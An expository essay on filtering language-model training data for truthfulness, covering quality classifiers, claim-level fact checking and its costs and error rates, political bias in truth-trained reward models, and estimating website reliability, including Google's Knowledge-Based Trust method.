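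*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels technical correctness separately, so pages can be filtered on correctness alone. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled a sample of pages, and a half-billion-parameter model trained on those labels then labelled 23.6 billion documents. The smaller model can store far fewer facts, so it probably relies heavily on how correct pages tend to look.

Essential AI, which developed the label, used it to build a mathematics corpus of pages that show reasoning and are technically correct. A model trained further on this corpus scored 21.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 4.8% for a model given more general web text. The team also built a second corpus by taking all pages about mathematics and ranking them with an existing mathematics classifier. A model trained further on that corpus scored 22.4%, so the correctness label had no visible advantage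 over an ordinary quality score. The two corpora differ in other ways, though, and a mathematics test is weak evidence of how well the label works on claims in history or medicine.

Comparisons of these newer scores with independently checked facts are hard to find. The news test of the rebuilt GPT-3 filter is still the most direct evidence, but that filter is a much cruder classifier.

### Filtering and growing compute

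The case for quality filters also depends on how much computing power a developer has. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares FineWeb-Edu with the less selective RefinedWeb corpus on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points for models with 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points for models with one billion.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this more systematically in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest kept about half of the sample, and the strictest, which used the DCLM quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The filtered versions were better for small models or short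 training. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of them. Adding pages with their words in random order even improved the large models.

Most developers train with far too little compute for this to matter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and the crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest of these.

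They did not measure truthfulness. Their main measure was loss on three other collections of text. One of these was ordinary web text, on which a model does well if it predicts common myths as often as they appear. They also used three easy benchmarks, of which only ARC-Easy tests much factual knowledge. They name factuality as a limitation and expect that a model trained on enough sentences calling Copenhagen the capital of France would learn that error.

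They argue from a small count that such text is rare. For questions from four MMLU subjects, they searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0. This is useful evidence about exam questions in subjects such as medical genetics, where few people have strong mistaken beliefs. The count does not cover subjects where misconceptions are popular, which is where filtering for accuracy would matter most.

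Their mathematical appendix is more helpful on this point. It assumes that a large, well-trained model gives an answer the same probability as that answer's share of the relevant training text. Let p be the share that is correct, and suppose that a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct text and a fraction b of the incorrect text. After filtering, the correct share is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

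For the brain myth, p is 0.4. A filter that keeps 2% of true and false sentences alike leaves it at 0.4. If the filter keeps true sentences twice as often as false ones, p′ is about 0.57, which makes the truth slightly more likely than the myth. In this model, a filter affects accuracy only through the ratio of b to a among texts about the same question, so strictness alone has no effect.

### Whether educational text is more accurate anyway

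In defense of quality filters, educational pages probably contain fewer falsehoods on average than the rest of the web. A filter that removes spam, horoscopes and miracle cures must remove many false claims, and the gains on MMLU suggest that models trained on the filtered text learn more correct facts.

But an average over the whole corpus can improve while the ratio for a particular question stays the same. Idahl and colleagues point out that educational filters favour science and history over entertainment, business and travel. If entertainment pages contain more errors, removing them lowers the overall share of false text without changing the claims about the brain on the remaining pages. The brain myth is also likely to appear on the pages the filter keeps, because people repeat it when they explain the brain to beginners. Outdated textbooks also have the style that the filter selects.

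The indirect benefit should therefore be largest where false claims appear on pages that look bad for other reasons, and smallest where they appear in competent explanations. To measure it, researchers could take pages on the same subject from just above and just below the cut-off and check a sample of claims from each group. A lower error rate above the cut-off would show that the filter improves accuracy in ways other than changing the mix of subjects.

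## Labelling the truth of documents at scale

The most direct way to separate factual from non-factual text would be to label every document in the corpus as true or false and train only on the true ones. Toxicity and quality filters already give each page a single score, but truth is harder to label this way because a typical page makes dozens of assertions. Some can be wrong while the rest are right, and someone has to look each one up.

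### What a truth label attaches to

Suppose a 2,000-token article makes 40 checkable claims, all of them true except that it dates the first Moon landing to 1968 instead of 1969. If a single false claim makes a document false, this article gets the same label as a page arguing that NASA staged the landings. If each claim on the web had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a page with 20 claims would be free of errors with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the rule would delete about a third of such pages. If "false" instead means that most of the claims are false, the article stays in the corpus with its wrong date.

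A novel's author isn't asserting the story, so a third label such as "not asserted" fits the novel better than "true" or "false". That label still doesn't suit the whole book, because a historical novel can describe the Battle of Waterloo accurately, and readers learn real facts from it.

An article that debunks the brain myth has to state the myth, often in the headline. A checker that compares each sentence with an encyclopaedia will find a false sentence and may reject the page, even though the author asserts only that people believe the myth and are mistaken. Deleting such pages would be a particularly bad error because they connect the myth to its correction.

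To label "Obama is president" in a news report from 2012, a checker working today has to determine whether it was true in 2012. That is easy if the report has a date. If it doesn't, the crawl date shows only that the page existed by then.

Contested scientific claims also need a date, because the accepted view may turn out to be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors thought stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium, and a checker relying on the textbooks of the time would have labelled their papers false. They won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005. While researchers still disagree about a claim, a label can accurately record only that they disagree.

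The hardest texts to label are misleading ones that contain no false sentences. Suppose a page reports that 38 people died in the week after their vaccination. If 200,000 people were vaccinated, and one person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year, about 38 of them would have died that week anyway. The sentence is true, but it leads readers to believe, wrongly, that the vaccine caused the deaths. A checker could catch this only by listing what the page implies as well as what it states, and people disagree much more about what a page implies.

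These cases suggest that a truth label should apply to a claim, together with who asserts it and the time it is about. The labels should include at least "contested", "not asserted" and "not enough evidence" besides "true" and "false". But a model trains on tokens, which are neither true nor false on their own, so after checking a claim, the developer still has to decide what to do with the words that express it, the sentence around them and the rest of the page.

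### Checking a text claim by claim

Most systems for checking claims follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text into claims, leaving out questions, instructions and opinions.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "He is president" becomes "Barack Obama was president of the United States in March 2012".
3. Search a reference work, a database or the web for evidence.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence".
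5. Combine the verdicts into a score or decision for the whole text.

Suppose a page reads, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1921." The first two steps could give five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Biography | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Biography | Supported |
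| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | List of laureates | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | List of laureates | Supported |
| Marie Curie's chemistry prize was in 1921 | List of laureates, which gives 1911 | Contradicted |

The page scores four out of five, or 80%. A checker that treats the last two rows as one claim would give it three out of four, or 75%. The score depends partly on how finely the checker splits sentences into claims, so two developers with the same cut-off could make different decisions about the same page.

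A second example page debunks the brain myth: "Many people think we use only 10% of our brains. Scans show activity throughout the brain. The idea began with a misquotation of the psychologist William James." The checker should extract from the first sentence the claim that many people believe the myth. Surveys support that claim, and the second sentence is also supported. The third probably gets "not enough evidence", because there are several competing accounts of where the myth came from. But if the checker drops "many people think" when it splits the page into claims, it extracts the myth itself, finds that the evidence contradicts it, and lowers the page's score even though the page was correcting the myth.

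Undecided verdicts like the one on William James are common, because family histories, local news and accounts of small companies are full of claims that no reference work covers. Deleting all unsupported claims would remove much of the rare knowledge in the corpus, but keeping them all would retain whatever people have made up on the same subjects.

Even deciding which sentences make claims can be difficult. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could sort sentences from Israel's parliament into claims worth checking, claims not worth checking, and sentences that make no factual claim. On sentences with a single claim, which should be easiest, GPT-4 matched the majority of human annotators 61% of the time and GPT-4o 59% with the best approach, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models trained specifically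 for the task did much better. Both GPT models are now old, and the test seems to have been tiny, perhaps 56 sentences, since every percentage reported for them corresponds to a whole number out of 56.

Developers can already find factual phrases with little compute if they don't need to judge which ones are worth checking. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that looks facts up instead of memorising them, so its training text needs every factual phrase marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the phrases in a small set of documents, and a much smaller model learned to do the same at scale. The smaller model outputs only positions in the original text, so it can't change the wording, whereas a model that writes out a list of claims may add some that aren't in the text. But the smaller model marks false dates as well as true ones, so this method covers only the first of the five steps.

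Small error rates add up when verdicts on individual claims are combined to judge a whole page. Suppose a checker labels 95% of true claims correctly and the rest "contradicted", and makes its errors independently. The probability that it makes no errors on a page of 20 true claims is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rule that rejects any page with a "contradicted" claim would then reject about 64% of such pages. To bring that below 10%, the checker would have to label at least 99.5% of true claims correctly.

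### How accurate human and model checkers are

The best-known studies of claim-level checking tested it on text written by models rather than on training data. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluated short biographies that three AI systems wrote about people who have Wikipedia articles. Paid annotators split each biography into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. When two annotators judged the same text, they agreed on roughly nine claims in ten. They found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. An automated version, which searched Wikipedia and used a language model to judge each claim, estimated the percentage of supported claims to within 2 points. But filtering training data requires correct judgments of individual claims, and the estimated percentage can be accurate even when many of those judgments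 are wrong, if the claims wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected balance out.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, reused about 16,000 of those claims to test a checker called SAFE. SAFE used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each claim so that it stood alone, send several queries to Google and reason about the results. Its verdicts matched the human annotators' labels for 72% of the claims. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. If those 100 cases are typical, the human labels were wrong for about 21% of all claims and SAFE's for at most 7%, not counting claims on which both made the same mistake.

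The annotators agreed with each other nine times out of ten but were often wrong, partly because they used only Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. A claim missing from Wikipedia but confirmed elsewhere would count as an annotator error, even though the annotators had followed their instructions. High agreement therefore shows only that checkers apply the same procedure to the same evidence. Labels made this way record whether a claim was found in Wikipedia, and a developer who treats them as labels of truth will discard accurate text about people and places that Wikipedia covers thinly.

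SAFE cost $0.19 per biography, about a twentieth of what the human annotators cost. It is an old system built on an old model, so a current one should do better. But the task was unusually easy, because biographies consist largely of names, dates and jobs that other sources also record.

There is less evidence on web pages, and most of it concerns labels for whole documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* measured how closely three large models agreed with two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when labelling the same pages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.88 and 0.95 on a page's broad subject, but between 0.51 and 0.61 on its technical correctness. Two of the three models had lower agreement on technical correctness than on any of the other eleven categories.

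The definition of the label may be part of the problem. The lowest of its five levels is for pages with significant errors, and the highest is for flawless content with formal proofs and "mastery of material". A page that correctly explains that water boils at 100°C at sea level would be unlikely to qualify for the top level. The scale combines accuracy with sophistication, so two models could agree about every fact on a page and still give it different labels.

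The half-billion-parameter model that labelled the whole corpus agreed more closely with the reference models (0.72 to 0.75) than did the 32-billion-parameter model it had learned from (about 0.52). The scoring method may explain this difference, which can't come from the smaller model knowing more facts. A labeller may give two labels for each category, and any overlap counts as agreement, so a model that often names two neighbouring levels will match more often. The calculation corrects for chance only approximately. Six people also labelled 1,150 pages, and each of them agreed more with the models than with the other people. They labelled subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level, but not correctness, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether people would accept the correctness labels.

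### The cost of checking a corpus

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens with one checkable claim per 50 tokens contains 200 billion claims. Checking them at one cent each would cost $2 billion. That price is plausible, because the biographies in the SAFE test averaged about 32 claims, which puts the cost per claim at about 0.6 cents for SAFE and 12 cents for the human annotators. At the human price, checking the corpus would cost around $25 billion. A person who checked one claim a minute for 2,000 hours a year would check 120,000 claims a year, so the corpus would take 1.7 million person-years of work.

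Labelling whole pages is far cheaper. Essential AI used about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion pages in all twelve categories, or less than four GPU-hours per million pages. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $180,000. Idahl and colleagues' labelling model uses 10.3 GPU-hours per million pages to label 18 properties. In one run with this model, nearly 4,000 GPUs labelled about 500 million pages in three and a half hours.

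These projects save money as FineWeb-Edu does, by using a large model only on a sample. *Organize the Web* (2025), for example, used a model with 405 billion parameters to label 80,000 pages by topic and format. It trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million cheaper labels and then on these 80,000, and used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. This works because topic and format show in the wording, but a classifier trained on 80,000 truth labels would have the same weakness as the style-based detectors.

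A developer could also reduce the number of checks by checking each distinct claim only once. The date of the Moon landing, for example, appears on a great many pages. If each distinct claim appeared 100 times on average, the 200 billion claims would shrink to 2 billion and the bill to $20 million. The $20 million is illustrative and excludes the cost of recognising when differently worded sentences make the same claim. The savings would be greatest for widely repeated claims, which include the popular misconceptions that a model is most likely to learn. A claim that appears on only one page would still need its own check.

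*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to count the incorrect factual claims in some of the documents in ClimbMix, a filtered web corpus from NVIDIA. This count is the closest thing to a truth label in the paper's data-selection experiment. Gemini also counted the reasoning steps in each document and how many were invalid. An AI agent then wrote programs that used these counts to choose training documents. It tested each program by training a small model on the chosen documents and measuring bits per byte on unseen ClimbMix text, a form of loss in which lower is better. The agent did the same with other kinds of information, such as document length and the variety of phrases.

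| Information available to the agent | Best result |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.9518 |
| Length and variety of phrases | 0.9504 |
| The three counts by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9502 |
| Everything, including topic, format and predictability | 0.9505 |

Meng and colleagues take the third row as evidence that factual and reasoning errors are useful signals. The evidence is weak. The counts beat length and phrase variety by 0.0002, while the random baseline alone varied by about 0.0008. The agent also received all three counts together, so the result doesn't show whether the count of false claims contributed anything. The experiment couldn't have detected a gain in truthfulness either, because the test text came from the same corpus and presumably contained the same errors.

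### What an imperfect checker removes

Suppose a developer could afford to run a checker on a million documents, 5% of which are false by the developer's chosen standard. Suppose also that the checker correctly labels 90% of the true documents and 90% of the false ones, which would be much better than the style-based detectors.

| | False documents | True documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 50,000 | 950,000 |
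| Removed | 45,000 | 95,000 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 855,000 |

The false share falls from 5% to about 0.6%, but about two-thirds of the deleted documents are true, because the checker had nineteen times as many true documents as false ones to judge. That fraction rises as false documents become rarer. If only 1% of the documents were false, the same checker would remove 9,000 false ones and 99,000 true ones.

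A developer with more text than the training run needs might accept losing 10% of the true documents, but the effect depends on which ones are lost. Random errors would only make the corpus smaller. A real checker errs more often on claims that are new, obscure or contrary to common belief, so true pages on those subjects would be the first to go. The 5,000 false documents that it keeps would probably mostly repeat plausible claims, such as widespread misconceptions, so the share of false text on those subjects might hardly fall.

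A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second checker, also 90% accurate, reviews only the 140,000 flagged documents, and the developer deletes those that both reject. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, the deletions fall to 40,500 false documents and 9,500 true ones. This removes 1% of the true text and leaves a corpus that is 1% false. Two language models trained on much the same web pages would share many mistakes, so the second would catch fewer of the first one's errors.

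### Who decides what counts as true

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that a developer treats as correct. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) argues that people always shape these labels by deciding what to measure, how to define it and whose judgement to accept. Its main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Forty English-speaking workers, who were told to value truthfulness among other things, ranked the model's answers and often disagreed about which was best. Munn, Magee and Arora add that methods for finding the truth by comparing many sources may find only the majority opinion.

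For many claims this objection has little force. Labellers may disagree about the date of the Moon landing, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion, and they can look it up. The objection is stronger for the other decisions that labelling requires. Somebody has to choose which claims to check, which reference works count as evidence, how to treat claims without support, and when a scientific dispute is over. The ulcer papers show what can go wrong when labellers settle scientific disputes by deferring to textbooks. Munn and colleagues also mention medical systems that failed in real hospitals because their labels left out the practical knowledge of experienced doctors. Such a dataset would be inadequate even if every label were accurate.

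Truth labels can also have political effects that nobody intended. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied these effects in reward models, which score text and which developers use in post-training to steer an assistant. They took base models from the Pythia family with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and trained them to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

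- TruthfulQA, with questions written to elicit common misconceptions
- FEVER, with claims about people, places and things in Wikipedia
- SciQ, with science questions
- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated.

The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The gap was largest on subjects such as labour unions and energy. The preference was weaker or reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

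Fulay and colleagues considered political content and style as possible causes of the left-leaning preference. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. Style could matter if, for instance, false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, which might lead a model to confuse the two. They trained a simple model that sees only sequences of three words, and it reproduced the preference on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style doesn't explain most of the result. They leave the cause open.

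The base models may have already learned from the web that certain political views tend to appear alongside scientific language, and training on truth may have strengthened the association. If so, the scorer has a bias that needs correcting. Another possibility is that some of the statements contain factual claims, for example about the climate, on which one side is more accurate. In that case, at least part of the gap reflects a real difference in accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, which may also have affected how convincing each side sounded.

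These were small reward models, and Fulay and colleagues did not filter a corpus with them. But a developer who trained a truth classifier on similar data and deleted the lowest-scoring pages could remove more opinion pieces from one political side than the other, even though most opinions are neither true nor false. A checker that works claim by claim is less prone to this bias because it should set opinions aside in its first step. It would also produce a list of verdicts that critics could inspect. Developers could test for the bias by running the filter on matched political texts before using it.

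### Using a model trained on the web to check the web

A language model is the only affordable way to check so many claims, but it learned most of what it knows from the kind of text it is supposed to check. Munn and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would place the Earth at the centre of the universe and find nothing in its training text to correct the error. If that model were used as a filter, it would reject Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun.

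A filter like this could make a corpus less accurate on topics where most people are wrong. In the example corpus, 60 sentences give the brain myth and 40 give the truth. Suppose the checker has learned the majority view, so it keeps 90% of the myth sentences and only 10% of the true ones. That leaves 54 myth sentences and 4 true ones, and the truth's share falls from 40% to about 7%. A model trained on the result would assign the myth a higher probability and be a worse checker for the next corpus. If the original proportions were reversed, the checker would favour the truth, and the filter would remove 90% of the myth sentences.

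Current assistants usually recognise the brain myth, because many pages discuss it as a myth and a model can learn to treat those pages as better informed. Errors that few people have noticed are a more serious problem, because the corpus contains little or no text correcting them. A model may sometimes detect these errors by reasoning, for example when a figure on one page contradicts figures on several others. In arithmetic and programming it can check a claim by running a calculation, but most claims about history or medicine cannot be tested this way.

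Letting the checker search for evidence, as *FActScore* and SAFE do, reduces its dependence on what it memorised. But if the search covers the open web, the checker may find the same misconception on other pages. The benefit depends on whether the evidence comes from a source, such as a register of births, a table of physical constants or a court record, that is more reliable than the page being checked. The developer then has to decide which sources to trust, and could apply that judgement to whole sources instead of individual claims.

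A common reply to these worries about cost and circularity is that labelling a small share of the claims is enough. Checking 0.1% of the 200 billion claims would cost $2 million at one cent each, or $24 million at the human annotators' rate, and the model could learn the difference between true and false from those examples. Labels on 0.1% of claims can't supply the facts needed to judge the other 99.9%. People who favour this approach hope that a capable model already has most of those facts and somehow represents which statements are true, so that the examples only have to show it which distinction to apply. They often suggest marking the labelled passages in the training text instead of using the labels to filter the rest.

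Several studies cited by Fulay and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They found patterns inside language models that correspond to whether a statement is true. In later work that Fulay and colleagues also cite, such patterns broke down after simple changes like adding a negation, which is a concern for a method that has to tell "birds can fly" from "birds cannot fly". In their own experiment, training models on a few thousand truth labels also gave the models a preference among political opinions. A small labelled set always fits several distinctions, such as true and false, mainstream and fringe, or formal and informal, and the developer can't be sure which one the model has learned.

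A safer use for a small set of careful labels is to measure how well a cheap checker works. If experts verified a random sample of 10,000 claims, using primary sources and not a language model, they could estimate the checker's overall error rate to within about one percentage point. At an assumed $5 per claim, the sample would cost $50,000. Dividing the same sample by subject would widen the margins of error, but it could show where the checker is accurate enough to use for deleting text and where it mostly repeats beliefs common on the web.

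## Estimating how reliable a source is, and weighting text by it

A developer who can't afford to check every claim could check a sample from each website and assume the rest of the site is about as accurate. At one cent per claim, checking 100 claims from each of 45 million websites would cost $45 million, compared with $2 billion for all 200 billion claims in the earlier example. If a site is right 80% of the time, 100 claims are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 8 percentage points.

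Weighting text by its source's reliability works only if a site's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly et al., 2018) argues that a site known to have published false information is likely to do so again. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov et al., 2021) points out that judging the source also lets people flag a likely false story the moment it appears. For training data, the more important advantage is that a source's record gives some information about claims that no reference work covers.

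Knowing a source's reliability also makes claim-checking more accurate. Suppose a checker judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly. On a site where 98% of claims are true, only about 16% of the claims it rejects are actually false. On a site where 60% of claims are true, about 86% of the rejected claims are false. A developer could therefore delete rejected claims from the second site and send those from the first for another check.

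### Ratings by people

Several organisations rate news sites by hand. The company NewsGuard uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It counts a site with fewer than 60 points out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a 10-point scale, where higher is worse, and labels it "low" or "very low" at 7 or more. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes and uses both systems, so that its results don't depend on one organisation's idea of an unreliable site.

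These ratings partly measure a newsroom's practices, such as whether it corrects its errors. A site that does so probably has fewer errors, but a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean that 80% of its claims are true. The reliability needed here is the probability that a claim from the source is correct, which has to be estimated separately or guessed from the score.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains (roughly, websites). The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others, though some of their examples show weaker agreement.

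| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

All four put the New York Times well above Breitbart, but their scores for Common Dreams range from 0.03 to 0.75. A developer who dropped every site below 0.60 would lose the Chicago Tribune only with the fact-checkers' scores. Across the full sets, that cut-off excludes 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated. Much of this gap could come from the choice of sites, because the fact-checkers rated 60 sites, most of them poor, and Ad Fontes Media rated 283, most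 of them good.

Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones, then calculated a single score for each site that best accounted for all the ratings. These scores explained 68% of the variation. Combining ratings reduces the influence of any one rater's bias, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

Coverage is a bigger problem than disagreement. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) maps the links between websites using Common Crawl data for late 2024, and each monthly map contains between 45 and 51 million domains. The 11,520 rated domains are at most about one in 4,000 of these. They hold a much larger share of the text because big news sites publish a lot, but almost all of them are news sites, so a chemistry department's teaching pages or an amateur historian's account of a village will rarely have a rating.

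Lists of bad sites are also limited because a site missing from them has usually not been judged by anyone. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two open lists into a set of 2,672 domains labelled fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire. Lin and colleagues had to turn a similar list into scores and gave every missing site a 1, including whatdoesitmean, which three other sets of raters scored at 0.11 or less. Including satire is also awkward for training data, because satire needs a label more than a penalty.

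### Predicting ratings for the rest of the web

Baly and colleagues tried to predict how factual a news site's reporting is, noting that lists of unreliable sites are incomplete and quickly go out of date. They used 1,066 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factual reporting: 542 high, 268 mixed and 256 low. For each site they collected 10 to 100 articles, its Wikipedia page, its Twitter profile, its web address and a measure of its traffic. Their classifier put 65% of the sites in the right group, compared with 51% for always answering "high". Using only whether a site had a Wikipedia page got 59% right, so a fair part of the gain came from recognising established outlets.

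Kondrup and colleagues used page text and links between sites to predict the combined score from Lin and colleagues. They report the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (every site gets the average score) | 0.167 |
| The site's name, given to GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| The site's name, given to GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 |
| Links to and from other sites | 0.128 |
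| Text of its pages | 0.118 |
| Text and links over several months | 0.107 |

The best method cut the error by about a third, but its worst error was still around 0.5, enough to confuse a site like Reuters with one like Fox News. GPT-5-mini did little better than guessing the average. Without web search, it gave no rating for between 20% and 40% of the domains, nearly always because it had too little information about them. It is a small model, and larger ones probably recognise more sites, but little has been written about most websites.

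Kondrup and colleagues also trained classifiers on 662,575 domains labelled reliable or unreliable, and the best reached 85% accuracy. Nearly all of those labels come from collections made for detecting phishing, where criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords. When the team trained a model on only the misinformation labels and tested it on the whole mixture, its accuracy was 47%. The 85% is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can identify sites that get facts wrong.

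New sites are even harder to judge because they have no reputation and few links, and language models let anyone fill one with articles faster than people can assess it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) proposes judging a site only from the articles it publishes over time, as an expert fact-checker would. Like the other predictors, the proposed system uses expert ratings as its standard, so it can at best agree with the experts.

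### Inferring reliability from the claims themselves

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) presents a method for estimating how reliable sites are without using ratings of them. The method assumes that a site is reliable if its claims are correct, and that a claim is probably correct if reliable sites make it. It alternates between estimating the reliability of sites and the correctness of claims, using each estimate to update the other.

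Each claim gives a value for some property of some subject, such as 1911 for the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize. A source's accuracy, A, is the probability that a value it gives is correct. The method assumes that every property has one true value and n possible false ones. The probability that a source gives a particular value v is then

- A, if v is the true value
- (1 − A)/n, if v is one of the false values.

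Dividing by n makes agreement count as evidence. An event has one correct year and many wrong ones, so two sites that make independent mistakes about the date will rarely give the same wrong year.

From these probabilities, Bayes' rule gives each value a score,

score(v) = ∏ nA/(1 − A),

where the product runs over all the sources that give v. A value that no source gives has a score of 1. The probability that v is true is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all n + 1 values.

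Dong and colleagues illustrate this with Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give the USA and two give Kenya. With A = 0.6 for every page and n = 10, each page contributes a factor of 15. The USA scores 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenya scores 15² = 225, and the nine values that no page gives score 1 each. The USA therefore has a probability of 99.5%.

In practice nobody knows A, so the method estimates it in rounds:

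1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, for example 0.8.
2. Calculate the probability of every value of every property, using the current accuracies.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A developer can also start from better estimates by comparing each source's claims with a trusted database. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public collection of facts.

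### Separating a site's errors from the software's

A site can look unreliable because software has misread it. For example, a program that extracts facts by matching patterns might infer from "A, the president of B" that A is a citizen of B, which is wrong when B is a company. Dong and colleagues report that extraction errors are far more common than false statements on the pages, so a method that ignores extraction errors will wrongly attribute them to the sites.

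In the paper's example, five programs read eight pages. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Some of the programs are poor, so together the five produce twelve readings of "USA" and twelve of "Kenya", which looks like a tie.

The solution is to add a second layer of estimates, for whether a page really contains the claim. Each program has a probability R of finding a claim that is on the page and a probability Q of reporting one that isn't. When a program reports a claim, the method multiplies the odds that the page contains it by R/Q. When the program doesn't report it, the method multiplies the odds by (1 − R)/(1 − Q). The best program in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so its report multiplies the odds by 99. The worst has R and Q both equal to 0.17, so its reports don't change the odds. For each of the four pages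 that some program misread as "Kenya", the method now estimates a probability of 7% or less that the page really contains that claim, which breaks the tie in favour of the USA.

The method estimates R and Q in the same rounds as its other values. When it recalculates a site's accuracy, it gives little weight to claims the site probably never made.

### What Google found

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. They scored only the pages and sites from which, by the method's estimate, they had correctly extracted at least five facts. These were 119 million pages, about 6% of the total, and 5.6 million of the 26 million sites.

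To check the high scores, Dong and colleagues examined ten facts from each of 100 randomly chosen sites that scored above 0.9. A site passed if at least nine facts were correct, at least nine had been read correctly from the page, at least nine concerned the site's main subject, and the facts weren't trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. The other 15 failed because facts were trivial, irrelevant or misread, and the paper attributes none of the failures to false statements. As an example of trivial facts, most of those from one site about Hindi films were that a film's language was Hindi.

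The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence based on the links to it. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. Forums often scored badly too. One answer site described Catherine Zeta-Jones as coming from New Zealand, although she was born in Wales.

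This is good evidence that sources with high scores tend to get simple facts right, and that popularity is a poor substitute for the score. The evidence about low scores is weaker because it comes from the gossip sites and a few examples. The method also covers only facts that fit into a database, so a health site could score well for listing doctors' birthplaces correctly even if it is wrong about what cures a cold.

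Starting from Freebase raised the method's score from 0.44 to 0.69 on a measure of how well it ranks true facts above false ones, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied most of the answers used for testing, so the comparison may overstate the benefit. Still, the score of 0.44 without that starting point suggests that agreement between websites isn't a strong guide to truth by itself.

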